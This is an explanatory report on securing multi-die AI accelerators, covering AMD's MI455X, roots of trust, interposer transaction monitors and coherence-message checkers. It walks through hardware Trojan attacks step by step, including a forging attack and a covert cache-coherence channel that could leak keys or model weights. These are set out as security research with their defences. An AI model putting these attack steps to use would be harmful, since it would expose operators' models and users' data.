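# Chiplet isolation, inter-chiplet communication control and end-to-end secure verification for AI accelerators

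## Why AI chips are built from several dies, and what that exposes

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the large matrix calculations that train and run machine-learning models. Most large accelerators now consist of several pieces of silicon, or dies, that each perform part of the system's function. Engineers call these dies chiplets. The manufacturer seals the chiplets, their memory and the wiring between them in a single unit called the package. The interposer is the layer under the chiplets that connects them. It is passive if it holds only wires and active if it also holds logic. The integrator is the company that buys or designs the chiplets and assembles the package.

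Splitting a chip this way creates a security problem. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual protections for on-chip networks assume one trusted company built both the network and its security features. A counterfeit or tampered die can reach its neighbours from inside the package.

Engineers have three kinds of defence. Isolation limits which memory addresses a chiplet may read or write, and which debug and configuration functions it may use. Communication control checks the messages that pass between chiplets and blocks those that break the rules. End-to-end verification gives an outsider, such as a cloud customer, evidence that the whole package contains the chiplets and firmware it should. None of these replaces the others. A package made entirely of genuine parts can still let one of them read everything, and a package with strong isolation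 and communication control is of little use to a customer who can't tell it from a fake.

### The limits on a single die

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which can expose an area of at most about 26 by 33 millimetres at once. This reticle limit caps an ordinary die at about 858 square millimetres. Makers can stitch several exposures together to make a larger die, but *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for estimating the cost of chiplet designs, cites the complications of stitching as one reason to use several dies instead.

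Even when a design fits well within the reticle limit, splitting it into smaller dies improves yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land on a wafer roughly at random, so a bigger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, a die of area A on a process with D defects per unit area works with probability e^(−AD). If D is 0.1 per square centimetre, a round number chosen for illustration, an 800 mm² die works about 45% of the time and a 200 mm² die about 82%. To get 800 mm² of working silicon, the maker then uses roughly 1,780 mm² of wafer with one large die, or 980 mm² with four small ones, provided it tests the small dies before assembly and discards the bad ones.

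Assembly reduces that saving. Graening and colleagues calculate the cost of a finished package by dividing the total cost of its dies, assembly and testing by the share of assemblies that pass. One bad bond therefore wastes every good die in the package, including memory. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes AMD's strategy as a bet that it will lose less to bad bonds than it would have lost to bad dies.

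Chiplets also let a company mix manufacturing processes, using the newest and most expensive one for the arithmetic units and an older one for the rest. The older process is better for some analog circuits. The company can also reuse a chiplet across products to spread the design cost. But Dana Neustadter of the chip-design firm Synopsys warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Cyber Threats Multiply With Commercial Chiplets* that one compromised chiplet could end up in cars, home devices and data centres at the same time.

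### One package: AMD's MI455X

AMD's Instinct MI455X is a good example because customers already run it. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said volume shipments began in the third quarter of 2026 (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

AMD's Instinct MI455X has two large dies side by side at the centre of the package, which AMD calls fabric and cache dies. Each has four compute dies on top and connects to six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM, memory dies piled on top of one another), as Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes. Two I/O dies handle the traffic that leaves the package, one for the other accelerators in the rack and one for the host processor and network cards. In total, the package has twelve logic dies and twelve memory stacks, with 320 billion transistors and 432 gigabytes of memory by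 AMD's count. The compute dies are made on a 2-nanometre process and the other logic dies on a 3-nanometre one. AMD reports that the previous generation, the MI350 series, had eight compute dies, two I/O dies and eight memory stacks.

The interposer has changed too. AMD's earlier accelerators used a single slab of silicon large enough to hold every die, but the reticle limit also constrained its size. The MI455X uses TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging, in which small silicon bridges connect neighbouring dies. Its fabric and cache dies do much of what an active interposer would do, since they lie under the compute dies and contain the network that links them.

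### The path of one memory request

When a program on one compute die needs a block of model weights that its local caches don't hold, the request travels through the package, and an attacker could interfere at every stage. Williams and colleagues name five such attacks: snooping, spoofing, modifying, diverting and man-in-the-middle.

1. The compute die sends out a read request with an address and, in a typical design, a label that identifies the sender. A compromised die could ask for an address it has no right to, or forge the label and pose as another die (spoofing).
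2. The request crosses the bond into the fabric and cache die below and enters the network-on-chip, the routers and wires that carry packets between the parts of the package. A malicious router could copy the request (snooping), change it, or send it to the wrong place (diverting).
3. It reaches the level-2 cache, of which each fabric and cache die holds 96 megabytes. If the block is there, the trip ends. Even an attacker who can't read the data may learn something here, because delays on shared hardware give away what the neighbours are doing.
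4. If the block isn't there, a memory controller passes the request on to an HBM stack. The controller may sit on the other fabric and cache die, in which case the request first crosses the bridge between the two. Anybody with a tap on either link sees addresses and data.
5. The memory stack returns the block. A tampered stack could return something else.
6. The data travels back to the compute die. An attacker who controls a point on both the outward and the return trip can answer in the memory's place, and neither end will notice. This is the man-in-the-middle attack.

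The host processor can read the accelerator's memory directly through an I/O die, so memory requests can enter through that die as well as start on a compute die.

An attacker would have to reach these places, and nobody has reported any of them as a flaw in the MI455X. But AMD describes encryption only for the links between accelerators, where it is optional, and mentions none for the links inside the package. There are engineering reasons to leave it out. Mike Borza of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that encryption at full speed takes up chip area, uses power and adds some delay. He said that in many cases it is enough to know that the right devices are present and that their packets arrive unaltered. That is reasonable as long as the dies at both ends can be trusted. If one of them can't be, encryption wouldn't help much either, since that die would hold the key.

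### Who might attack, and what they would want

A malicious supplier can sell the integrator a counterfeit chiplet, or a working one that contains a hardware Trojan (a malicious change hidden in the circuit). The integrator would have difficulty detecting either. *ToSHI*, a threat assessment for multi-die packages by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, notes that the integrator receives neither the layout files nor the test patterns, and that only the chiplet's designer could properly vouch for it.

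The foundry, which makes the dies, has the layout files, so it can insert its own Trojan or make extra copies to sell. The threat model in *SAFE-SiP* (2025), a proposal for checking chiplet identities, also covers a foundry that hides a backdoor in the interposer to listen to the traffic, and an integrator that extracts the secret signatures of genuine chiplets to reuse or overproduce them. Chiplet vendors therefore also have reason to distrust integrators and foundries. In *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025), which sorts attacks by viewpoint, the vendor's main worry is that one of them will steal or duplicate its design.

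An attacker can run hostile software without access to the factory. The software may be another customer's program or the operating system of the cloud company that owns the machine. An operator can divide one MI455X into up to eight partitions for separate virtual machines, so unrelated customers may well share a package.

Someone who holds the finished package, perhaps a thief or a technician, can also attack it. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an attacker can measure power draw or timing, disrupt the circuit with laser or electromagnetic pulses, or cut into it with an ion beam to read out its contents. Researchers have tried physical attacks on systems that run language models, mostly on conventional single-die chips.

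The main assets in AI use are model weights, user data and cryptographic keys. The weights can be worth tens of millions of dollars, and Scott Best of the chip company Rambus warned in the same Semiconductor Engineering article against leaving them unencrypted in memory. One MI455X can hold about 800 billion four-bit parameters, so a single package may contain an entire large model. User data includes prompts, outputs and the intermediate results the accelerator stores while processing a conversation.

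Encryption keys are easy to steal because they are much smaller than model weights. A hidden channel leaking a thousand bits a second would take about 110 years to leak 432 gigabytes of memory, but only a quarter of a second to leak a 256-bit key. A defence that only slows leaks can therefore protect the weights and still expose the key that decrypts them.

Knechtel and colleagues argue that language models increase the risk, because inference moves weights and intermediate results between chiplets in large and very predictable patterns. A malicious chiplet might use those patterns to work out a model's architecture or steal its weights. They did not test this experimentally, and they note that published work has looked at single-die chips and left the multi-vendor case open.

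How much the malicious supplier matters depends on who supplies the chiplets, which at present is almost always one company. All the chiplets in a given package except the HBM come from the same source, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Standards Aim For Plug-n-Play*. Wong (2026), in *Reflecting on the 2026 Chiplet Summit*, found the same pattern in high-end AI chips and called the open chiplet market "a work in progress". Williams and colleagues, who focus on untrusted suppliers, agree that one vendor designs nearly all the chiplets in today's systems and a second company manufactures them. The threat from many suppliers is therefore mostly a future one. Best names the US Department of Defense as the buyer pushing hardest for packages with silicon from several vendors, and it needs dozens of units where a commercial customer would need millions.

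The rest of the list applies to packages on sale now. TSMC makes AMD's dies, outside memory makers supply its HBM, cloud customers run code that nobody else has inspected, and people handle the hardware.

### Root of trust, secure boot, measurement and attestation

Every check on a device relies on an earlier one, back to the root of trust. This is the hardware where the chain of checks starts, and everyone must trust it without proof. It is typically a small block that holds start-up code nobody can change and a private key that never leaves the block.

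Suppose a package has a root of trust on its base die and a compute die above it. The manufacturer signed versions 7 and 8 of the compute die's firmware, the low-level software that starts the die, and later found a security hole in version 7.

In secure boot, the root of trust checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware at power-on. If an attacker has changed even one byte, the check fails and the compute die stays off. Before the firmware takes effect, the root of trust also computes and records a measurement of it. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other file will match.

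Before uploading weights, a customer sends the package a fresh random number. The root of trust signs that number together with the measurement and returns both in a signed report, called an attestation. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The customer checks the report's signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the published value for version 8. If the package is running version 7, secure boot will have allowed it because version 7's own signature is valid, but the customer will see the wrong measurement and not upload the weights.

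The MI455X has a root of trust that supports SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard that components use to authenticate themselves, report measurements and agree on keys. Attestation can't reveal a Trojan in the circuit itself, because the firmware hash stays the same. Tashdid and colleagues state that their scheme for authenticating chiplets does not detect Trojans either, and they leave that to testing.

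Designers of multi-die chips must also decide where to put the root of trust. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, describes a single root on the base die, to which every chiplet must identify itself at power-up before it may start. Rob Fisher of the chip designer Imagination Technologies expects that each chiplet will need its own root, plus something above them to coordinate. Fisher's version takes silicon area and power that a small chiplet may not have to spare. Williams and colleagues object to a third arrangement, a dedicated security chiplet, because an untrusted factory could compromise it like any other chiplet, and because it can monitor only the traffic that the network exposes to it.

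### Why a trusted execution environment stops at the edge of the die

Many processors offer a trusted execution environment, a hardware-enforced boundary that the host's operating system and operator cannot read across. Williams and colleagues and Knechtel and colleagues both say that this boundary does not cover the whole package, and give Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX as examples. The two papers share several authors, who favour putting the security in the interposer and so have some stake in the claim, but the way these environments work supports the claim.

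A trusted execution environment consists of checks built into a particular processor's circuits. TrustZone, for instance, marks each memory request as secure or non-secure. Inside one die, the designer controls every circuit that can set the mark. A request from a neighbouring die arrives with the mark set by that die, so a malicious die can mark its own requests as secure. SGX encrypts protected memory, and the processor decrypts it only within its own boundary. An accelerator on another die would see ciphertext, which it can't compute on. It needs the key or a plaintext copy, and once it has either, keeping the data secret also depends on the accelerator's security.

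To extend the boundary, the processor has to establish what the neighbouring die is, agree on keys with it, and rely on it to enforce the same rules. A company that designs both dies can build this in. AMD says the MI455X supports a trusted execution environment and that a virtual machine's protection can span several accelerators, but it doesn't explain how the dies within one package divide the enforcement. An integrator who buys dies from different companies needs either a standard that all of them follow or a place to put checks where no chiplet can bypass them.

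## The NYU interposer that checks every memory request

The interposer is one place where a chiplet can't avoid a check, since the wiring between chiplets runs through it. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019), in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, a team centred on New York University, put the checks into an active interposer and made it the only route by which chiplets can communicate. The same six researchers published a fuller version in 2020 as *2.5D Root of Trust: Secure System-Level Integration of Untrusted Chiplets*. ("2.5D" is the industry's term for dies placed side by side on an interposer.)

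The researchers assume that any chiplet may contain a hardware Trojan or run malicious software, and they don't try to find out which ones do. Their approach requires a trusted company to design and make the interposer, and a trusted facility to assemble the package. They think this is affordable because an interposer can use an old manufacturing process. A trusted domestic factory usually can't offer the newest process, but it can make a 65- or 90-nanometre interposer, and the integrator can buy fast chiplets on the open market. The intended customers are government agencies that build small numbers of large systems.

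Valamehr and colleagues earlier proposed stacking a security monitor on top of an ordinary processor. The monitor relied on taps built into the processor, so a factory that tampered with the taps could feed it false data. The NYU design requires no support from the chiplets. The NYU team also considered a passive interposer with a separate security chiplet, but rejected it mainly because that chiplet would be a bottleneck for all traffic. Other designers prefer to put the root of trust on a chiplet.

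### Why a chiplet can't fake its identity

A chiplet that labels its own requests can forge the label. In the NYU design, a network interface in the interposer, directly behind the chiplet's electrical contacts, adds the label. Each interface has a single number built into it and marks every request with that number, so requests from the component on interface 1 are always marked as coming from 1, whatever the component sends.

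The interface also delivers only data addressed to its own component. The 2020 paper gives the example of a malicious core, processor 1, trying to interfere with processor 2. Processor 1 can't read processor 2's exchange with a memory chiplet because its interface never passes that data on, and it can't pose as processor 2 because its requests leave marked with a 1. The team therefore considers all five attacks on the network, from snooping to man-in-the-middle, physically impossible for the chiplets to carry out, so no software has to detect them.

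This guarantee covers the interface, not the program behind it. In the test system, each processor core has its own interface. An accelerator chiplet may run many programs behind a single interface, and if two customers shared that chiplet, the interposer would give both the same number. Something on the chiplet would have to tell them apart, but the design assumes the chiplet can't be trusted.

### How the transaction monitor works

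A correctly identified chiplet can still request data it shouldn't have, so the team placed a transaction monitor in front of each memory chiplet.

1. The interface adds the sender's number, and the network carries the request to the monitor of the memory chiplet that holds the address.
2. The address protection unit compares the request with a list of policies. Each policy has four fields: the permitted requester, a base address, a mask that sets the size of the region, and a permission. The permission is a two-bit code for read-only, write-only or both.
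3. If the request is a write, the data protection unit also compares the value with a list of restricted values. Each of these policies names a requester, an address and its mask, and a data value and its mask.
4. An access filter passes an approved request to the memory. It drops any other request before it reaches the memory, sends an error message back to the requester and alerts the secure core.

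The monitor denies any request that matches no address policy. It always returns the same error message, and the designers intended the check to take equally long whether it allows or denies the request. A malicious chiplet that probes the memory therefore can't tell a protected region from an unused one.

The secure core is a small Arm processor inside the interposer. It assigns tasks to the chiplets, divides up the shared memory and writes the policies each task needs. It doesn't handle individual requests, so it doesn't slow them down. When a task ends, the core should clear the task's memory before removing its policies, or the next task could read leftover data. In Nabeel and colleagues' original design, a trusted unit that could sit outside the package wrote the policies.

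### A worked example

Suppose a policy lets requester 2 read the 256 megabytes of memory starting at address 0x80000000. The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits. The mask is 0xF0000000, which has ones in the first four bits and zeros in the rest. A bitwise AND with this mask keeps the first digit of an address and sets the others to zero. The address passes if the result equals the base address, 0x80000000.

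- 0x80001000 AND 0xF0000000 = 0x80000000. This equals the base, so the address passes.
- 0x90000040 AND 0xF0000000 = 0x90000000. This differs from the base, so the address fails.

The other fields have to match as well. If requester 2 tries to write to 0x80001000, the monitor blocks it because the policy allows only reading. If requester 3 tries to read the same address, no policy covers the request, so the monitor blocks that too.

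The mask in the NYU papers is the other way round, with ones in the bits that may vary. The region runs from (base AND NOT mask) to (base OR mask), and the mask for this example would be 0x0FFFFFFF. The two conventions agree for regions like this one, whose size is a power of two and which start at a multiple of that size, but they differ for irregular regions. One policy in the 2020 paper covers 0x40020000 to 0x4002006C with the mask 0x0000006C. The address 0x40020010 lies inside that range, but a simple mask test would reject it. The hardware has to compare each address with both ends to enforce the ranges as published.

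### What the data check can and can't catch

The data protection unit is meant to stop a chiplet that is allowed to handle a secret from copying it into shared memory. In the team's example, the secret is a cryptographic key with the value 0x0BADBEEF, and the monitor blocks core 2 from writing that value to a large region of memory.

The data check looks like the weakest part of the design. It matches a secret by its exact bits, apart from any the mask excludes, so a Trojan could evade it by inverting every bit of the key before writing it. The policy also has to contain the secret, so the secure core must have a copy of every key it protects. The check cannot cover model weights, which run to hundreds of gigabytes, because the standard configuration has room for only 16 data policies per monitor.

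The unit is better suited to small control values. The team uses it to protect a semaphore, a shared register that records which core may use some data. Core 2 may set its own bit in the register but may not clear core 1's. An address policy couldn't express this rule, because both cores need to write to the same address.

### The simulated attacks

Both versions use the same test system, which has 64 Arm Cortex-M0 microcontroller cores split evenly across four chiplets, plus four memory chiplets with one megabyte each. The team simulated the hardware and produced complete chip layouts with commercial design tools, but did not manufacture it.

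Nabeel and colleagues simulated four attacks, and the monitor blocked them all. In the first, a core tried to access an address outside its permitted region. In the second, a core tried to write the secret key to shared memory. In the third, two cores ran the same calculation as a cross-check, and one tried to access the other's result. In the fourth, a core tried to clear another core's semaphore. The 2020 version repeated the key and semaphore attacks and added one against a fast Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing calculation, split across the cores. A core tried to overwrite its neighbour's intermediate result at 0x40020070, the one word between its own two permitted ranges, and the monitor blocked that as well.

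These tests show that the circuit enforces the policies it is given. Knechtel and colleagues wrote each policy with the attack already in mind, so the tests are little evidence of whether an integrator would write the right policies for a large program. They left the software that would manage policies in a working system for future work. They suggest that language models might one day generate the policies from a description of the architecture and the operating system's permissions, but they haven't tried it.

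The threat model also excludes side channels, physical attacks by whoever holds the package, and anything that happens entirely within one chiplet. The 2019 paper excludes Trojans in the memory chiplets as well. The 2020 paper proposes an optional defence against these, in which the monitor would compute an error-correcting code for each write, store it in a separate trusted memory chiplet and compare it when the data comes back. The team couldn't build this because their 90-nanometre library contained no memory blocks. The code would catch accidental errors and careless tampering. But it has only four check bits for each eight-bit byte, so every byte value shares its code with 15 others, and a malicious memory chiplet could swap one for another without detection. Such codes are therefore not cryptographic protection, though Williams and colleagues describe them that way.

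### Delay, power and area

The address check adds no clock cycles, because it runs during a phase of the bus protocol that happens anyway. The data check added one cycle to every write in the 2019 version, but in the 2020 version it adds one only to writes that a data policy covers. That is faster, but a core that timed its own writes might learn which ones are being checked.

The first version also slowed the clock. With a 65-nanometre interposer, Nabeel and colleagues measured 14.1% more power use and a 20.2% longer critical delay (the delay along the circuit's slowest path, which limits clock speed) than in the same system without security. With a 90-nanometre interposer, the delay was about 64% longer than in the unsecured system.

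The 2020 version did much better. Compared with an unsecured system that used the same chiplets and also had a 90-nanometre interposer, delay rose by 1.13%, power by 12.95% and the area of the logic cells by 9.18%. The dies didn't grow, because the chiplets' size and arrangement determine how big the interposer has to be, and it had empty space.

These figures are for 16 address policies and 16 data policies per monitor. The team also tried 32, 64 and 128 of each, and most of the overheads roughly doubled at each step. If power followed that pattern, 128 policies of each kind would about double the power of the whole test system. The cores in this system are tiny, though, so the same additions would be proportionally smaller in a system with a bigger processor.

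### The later physical design

Park, Kim and colleagues, including several of the NYU researchers, applied the idea to a more realistic system in *Design Flow for Active Interposer-Based 2.5D ICs* (2020). The system has 64 RISC-V cores on 28-nanometre chiplets, above a 65-nanometre active interposer that contains the network, the security monitors and four voltage regulators. The comparison system has a passive interposer and no security features, and its network and regulators are separate chiplets.

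| Measure | Passive interposer, no security | Active interposer with monitors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest voltage drop | 106.30 mV | 27.94 mV | −73.7% |
| Footprint | 10.8 × 10.8 mm | 8.8 × 10.8 mm | −18.5% |
| Interposer utilisation (share filled with logic) | 0% | 2.68% | |
| Interposer power | 172.8 mW | 167.2 mW | −3.2% |
| Current drawn by the whole system at 0.9 V | 9.687 A | 9.605 A | −0.8% |

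The gains in this table come from the active interposer. The comparison changes both the interposer and the security, so it does not show that security has no overhead or improves the design by itself. Park and colleagues attribute the lower voltage drop mainly to placing the regulators inside the interposer, which shortens the power path, though they had to analyse the two systems with different tools. The footprint shrank because the network and regulators no longer needed their own space on the surface.

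The 3.2% saving applies to the interposer alone, although Williams et al. and Knechtel et al. both present it as a saving in total system power. At a fixed voltage, power is proportional to current, so the saving for the whole system is under 1%.

Park and colleagues also compared the active interposer with and without the security monitors, which is a fairer measure of the monitors' overhead. The monitors raised the number of logic cells in the interposer from about 133,000 to 481,000 and its power from 66.7 to 167.2 milliwatts. Without them, the active interposer would have used about 61% less power than the passive one, and adding them used up nearly all of that saving. Relative to the complete system, the monitors' overhead is still modest, at 1.17% more power and 4.56% more gates.

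The secured interposer should lose little yield because its utilisation is only 2.68%, up from 1.58% without the monitors. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces estimates by Kannan and colleagues for a process with 0.2 defects per square centimetre. The estimated yield is 94.1% for a passive interposer, 93.9% with 1% of the area active, 92.4% with 10% active and 61.5% for a fully active interposer.

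The French research institute CEA-Leti and STMicroelectronics have built a prototype with 96 cores on six chiplets and an active interposer, also made at 65 nanometres. It did not contain the NYU monitors.

### Hiding the wiring from the chiplet foundry

The same division of labour gives some protection during manufacture. In split manufacturing, the designer sends different parts of a chip to different factories so that no untrusted factory sees the whole design. Traditionally, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted facility adds the upper layers. With an interposer, the split is between the chiplets and the interposer. The foundry that makes the chiplets never sees the interposer's wiring, so it doesn't know how the chiplets connect. This makes it harder to copy the system or to work out where a Trojan would do the most damage. With an active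 interposer, the designer can hide logic as well as wiring.

The secrecy is imperfect because layout software tends to place connected parts close together, so an attacker can guess at missing wires from the positions of the visible parts. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) reviews several such attacks on conventional chips and finds that they recover the hidden connections with varying success. *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (2019) points out that split manufacturing does nothing against a malicious end user, so the protection ends once the product ships. Split manufacturing probably also hides less when the chiplets are standard products, since anyone can look up what they do.

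The transaction monitors don't depend on this secrecy. A chiplet foundry that knew the whole design still couldn't alter the monitors, because a different factory makes them.

### Would it work on an AI accelerator?

All the measurements above come from systems of general-purpose processor cores, and nobody has evaluated these designs on an AI accelerator in production. The 2020 paper says that the monitors could also check an accelerator's requests to shared memory. This is plausible because these requests look much like a processor's, although the amount of traffic is very different.

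A stack of HBM4, the current generation of HBM, can deliver up to 2 terabytes a second, according to the standard's announcement on Business Wire. A monitor that passed 64 bytes every cycle at 1 gigahertz would handle 64 gigabytes a second, so one stack would need about 32 monitors in parallel. An HBM4 stack has 32 independent channels, so each channel could have its own monitor. A package with twelve stacks, like AMD's MI455X, would need 384 monitors.

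The published designs are far slower than that. The 2020 test system moves four bytes per cycle at roughly 100 megahertz, or about 0.4 gigabytes a second through each monitor. Park and colleagues ran their interposer at 200 megahertz and its chiplets at 1 gigahertz. Their network carries five bytes per cycle, including headers. If an accelerator's interposer were limited to 200 megahertz, each stack would need 160 monitors even with the wider 64-byte path. A read check in this design takes four cycles, or 20 nanoseconds at 200 megahertz. Pipelining lets the monitor accept new requests during the check, so the delay needn't reduce throughput.

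Area looks like less of an obstacle. Going by the utilisation figures, each of the eight monitors in the RISC-V system takes up about 0.13 square millimetres, so 384 of them would need about 50 square millimetres. That is small beside a package full of reticle-sized dies, though a 64-byte data path would make each monitor larger.

Park's team avoided a bottleneck partly because most of their traffic never reached the monitors. Each processor chiplet connects directly to its own cache chiplet, and only requests for external memory go through the network. Large caches absorb much of a processor's traffic, but an accelerator running a language model keeps streaming weights from memory, so most of its traffic would pass through the monitors. The direct connection also leaves a gap in the protection, because a malicious cache chiplet could alter the data it returns to its processor undetected.

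Model weights suit the monitor quite well because they sit in large blocks that don't need to change during inference, so a single read-only policy could cover many of them. The intermediate results of users' conversations are harder to cover. They grow and move as the conversations go on, so the secure core would have to keep rewriting its policies or grant wider access than necessary. The policies would also need wider address fields, since the published ones use 32-bit addresses, which reach 4 gigabytes, and the MI455X's 432 gigabytes require 39 bits.

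A bigger difficulty is that the design depends on a simple interposer that a trusted factory can make with old equipment. But the layer beneath the MI455X's compute dies uses a 3-nanometre process from the same foundry that makes those dies. Monitors in that layer could still guard against a hostile program or a bad chiplet from another supplier. They would not protect against the foundry, which would also make the monitors.

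A cloud customer would also have no way to confirm that the monitors were there. Williams and colleagues leave to future work secure boot and support for UCIe, an open standard for links between chiplets. They acknowledge that the transaction monitors ignore cache-coherence messages, which a malicious chiplet can use to reach memory that its address policies forbid.

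## Checking cache-coherence messages between chiplets

Processors with caches exchange coherence messages, which are neither reads nor writes, and the NYU monitors have no rules for them. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) shows that a malicious chiplet can exploit these messages, and presents checkers for the interposer designed to stop such attacks. Three of the six researchers behind the NYU design also worked on this paper.

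### Two chiplets and one memory line

A cache keeps copies of memory in fixed-size blocks called lines, which are 64 bytes long in this system. Suppose chiplets A and B both have a copy of a line containing the value 5. If A changed its copy to 6 and did nothing else, B would continue to read 5. The cache-coherence protocol is designed to prevent this.

Chacon and colleagues use MOESI Hammer, a protocol found in many AMD processors. Before A can write, it must send a request for exclusive ownership, called a GETX, to a directory at the memory controller. The directory keeps only rough records of which core has which lines, so if it has no entry for the line, it broadcasts an invalidation to every core. Each core discards any copy it has and acknowledges. Once A has all the acknowledgements, it owns the line and can write the 6. If B then reads the line, the directory forwards the request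 to A, which supplies the 6 from its cache. Main memory may still contain the old 5 until A evicts the line and writes it back.

The operating system does not check coherence messages. Its page tables specify which memory pages each program may use, and the processor core consults them when a program issues a read or a write. The cache controller generates coherence messages after that check. The messages contain physical addresses but no permissions, and the directory grants any request that follows the protocol. A hardware Trojan in the cache controller can therefore request any cache line in the system without software detecting it.

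### The forging attack

A year later, the group published its most serious attack, the forging attack, in *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (Chacon, Williams and colleagues, 2022). The paper first describes four simpler attacks, in which a Trojan reads passing messages, poses as another core, changes a message's type or diverts a message. The last three can leave caches inconsistent or lock up the system, but none of the four lets the attacker choose what a victim will read. The forging attack combines them to do that, targeting a cache line that belongs to a program on another chiplet.

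1. The Trojan watches the broadcast invalidations until the target address appears.
2. It sends a GETX for that line.
3. The directory broadcasts an invalidation. The other cores give up their copies and acknowledge, and the Trojan receives the line's contents.
4. The Trojan hides these replies from its own core's cache records, so nothing else on its chiplet registers the transaction.
5. It announces that it is evicting a modified line, and the directory acknowledges.
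6. It sends false data, which the directory writes to memory. The victim reads it the next time it needs the line.

Every message in this exchange is legal, and to the directory the exchange is an ordinary change of owner followed by a write-back. Unlike an attack that alters packets in transit, this one doesn't require the Trojan to be on the path between the victim and the memory.

Chacon and colleagues ran the attack in gem5, a computer architecture simulator. The victim program filled an array with zeros and ones, then read the entries back and added them up. The Trojan changed the first entry from 1 to 5, and the victim used the wrong value. This is good evidence that the protocol permits the attack. But the researchers gave the Trojan its target in advance, and a real attacker would have to work out which broadcast addresses mattered. An attacker who wanted model weights could stop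 after step 3, which already delivers the data.

### Why checking reads and writes isn't enough

A transaction monitor's policies cover only reads and writes, so they have no rules for ownership requests, invalidations or acknowledgements. They also have no rule for data sent directly from one chiplet's cache to another's in reply to an ownership request.

A monitor that inspected write-backs would act too late to stop the forging attack. It ought to block the last step, a write to a forbidden address, but by then the Trojan may already have taken the newest version of the data from the victim's cache. Blocking the write-back would then leave the victim with an out-of-date value from memory.

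GETXspy, the attack in the 2021 paper, evades such a monitor because no chiplet touches memory it isn't allowed to use. It uses an ordinary program on one chiplet as the spy and a Trojan on another as the receiver. The spy writes only to its own memory, at addresses that map to one of two groups of cache slots, one representing 0 and the other 1. It uses 16 addresses per group, enough to make every write miss the caches. Each miss makes the directory broadcast the address to all cores, and the Trojan decodes the message from the sequence of addresses.

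In simulation, the spy sent 128 bits in 28,924 cycles at 1 gigahertz, or about 4.4 million bits a second. The published figure is 4.22 megabits a second, apparently because a megabit was taken as 2^20 bits. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take 58 microseconds, and sending the 432 gigabytes of memory in an AMD MI455X would take about nine days. The channel used 0.013% of the network's bandwidth, so traffic volume alone would be unlikely to reveal it.

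The Trojan can also work without a spy, by watching the broadcasts for the addresses that other chiplets write to. Some protocols keep exact records of which cores have a copy of the data and send invalidations only to those cores. Chacon and colleagues note that the Trojan would then first have to send a fake read request to be added to the record.

### The two coherence message checkers

The checkers sit in the routers of a trusted active interposer and use a table of permissions. The table divides physical memory into equal regions and gives each chiplet a two-bit code for each region: 00 for no access, 01 for read-only and 11 for read and write. The simulated system has 4 gigabytes of memory in 64 regions of 64 megabytes. With eight chiplets, the table takes 1,024 bits, and the copies in all twelve checkers total 1.5 kilobytes.

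A trusted operating system on the interposer maintains the table. When a program first accesses a new page, the ordinary operating system must request memory from the trusted one, which updates the permissions before it hands over the page.

The first checker, CMC-1, is at the boundary between each chiplet and the interposer, and examines every message that leaves the chiplet. For example, if a Trojan in chiplet 3 sends a GETX for a line in a region that only chiplets 0 and 1 may use, CMC-1 uses the upper bits of the address to find the region's entry, reads 00 for chiplet 3 and rejects the message. The forging attack therefore fails at its second step. CMC-1 also rejects messages with another chiplet's core number, an invalid type, or a destination that the type doesn't allow.

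The second checker, CMC-2, is at each memory controller and filters the messages the directory sends. When the directory broadcasts an invalidation, CMC-2 withholds it from any chiplet without access to the region. The requester can't continue without a response for that chiplet's cores, so CMC-2 sends it a negative acknowledgement on their behalf. Withholding the invalidation is safe because a chiplet without access to a region can't have copies of its lines. The trusted operating system must therefore clear a chiplet's caches before revoking its access to a region, or CMC-2 would withhold an invalidation from a cache that needed it.

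CMC-1 adds two pipeline stages, one for the permission lookup and one for the check. CMC-2 adds the same two stages and a third, in which it can change the message. The interposer runs at 250 megahertz, so each stage takes 4 nanoseconds. CMC-1 therefore adds a delay of 8 nanoseconds and CMC-2 adds 12.

To test the design, the researchers injected malicious messages where the cores connect to the network. The checkers caught spoofed, modified and diverted messages before they entered the interposer's network. When the researchers ran GETXspy again, the Trojan received none of the spy's requests.

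The permissions apply to whole chiplets, so if two chiplets may both write to a region, a Trojan in one can still forge messages about the other's data there. This is a bigger limitation for accelerators than for processors, because the compute dies in a package share most of their memory when one large model runs across all of them. A read-only code for the weights would stop a Trojan from changing them but not from reading them. The checkers would protect more in a package split between customers, provided the partitions follow chiplet boundaries. The table would also have to grow, because 64 regions in an MI455X would be almost 7 gigabytes each. Regions of 64 megabytes would need about 6,900 entries.

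### What the checks cost

The simulated system has eight chiplets with eight RISC-V cores each, running at 1 gigahertz. The tests used part of SPEC 2006, a standard set of processor benchmarks. When programs ran one at a time, the checkers slowed them by about 4% on average. The programs *povray*, *hmmer* and *libquantum* slowed little or not at all, while the speech recogniser *sphinx3* slowed by about 27%.

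The checkers increased average packet delay by 39%. *Sphinx3* sent more packets than the other programs because about 68% of its level-2 cache accesses missed, and each miss sends messages through the checkers. Its packets weren't much slower than the other programs'.

Most of the added delay came from waiting to enter the network, and this wait rose by about 80%. Time inside the network fell by 5–10% because CMC-2 removed some of the traffic. Adding virtual channels, which are separate queues that share one physical link, cut the average loss to around 2% and helped *sphinx3* considerably. Doubling the width of the interposer's links made little difference.

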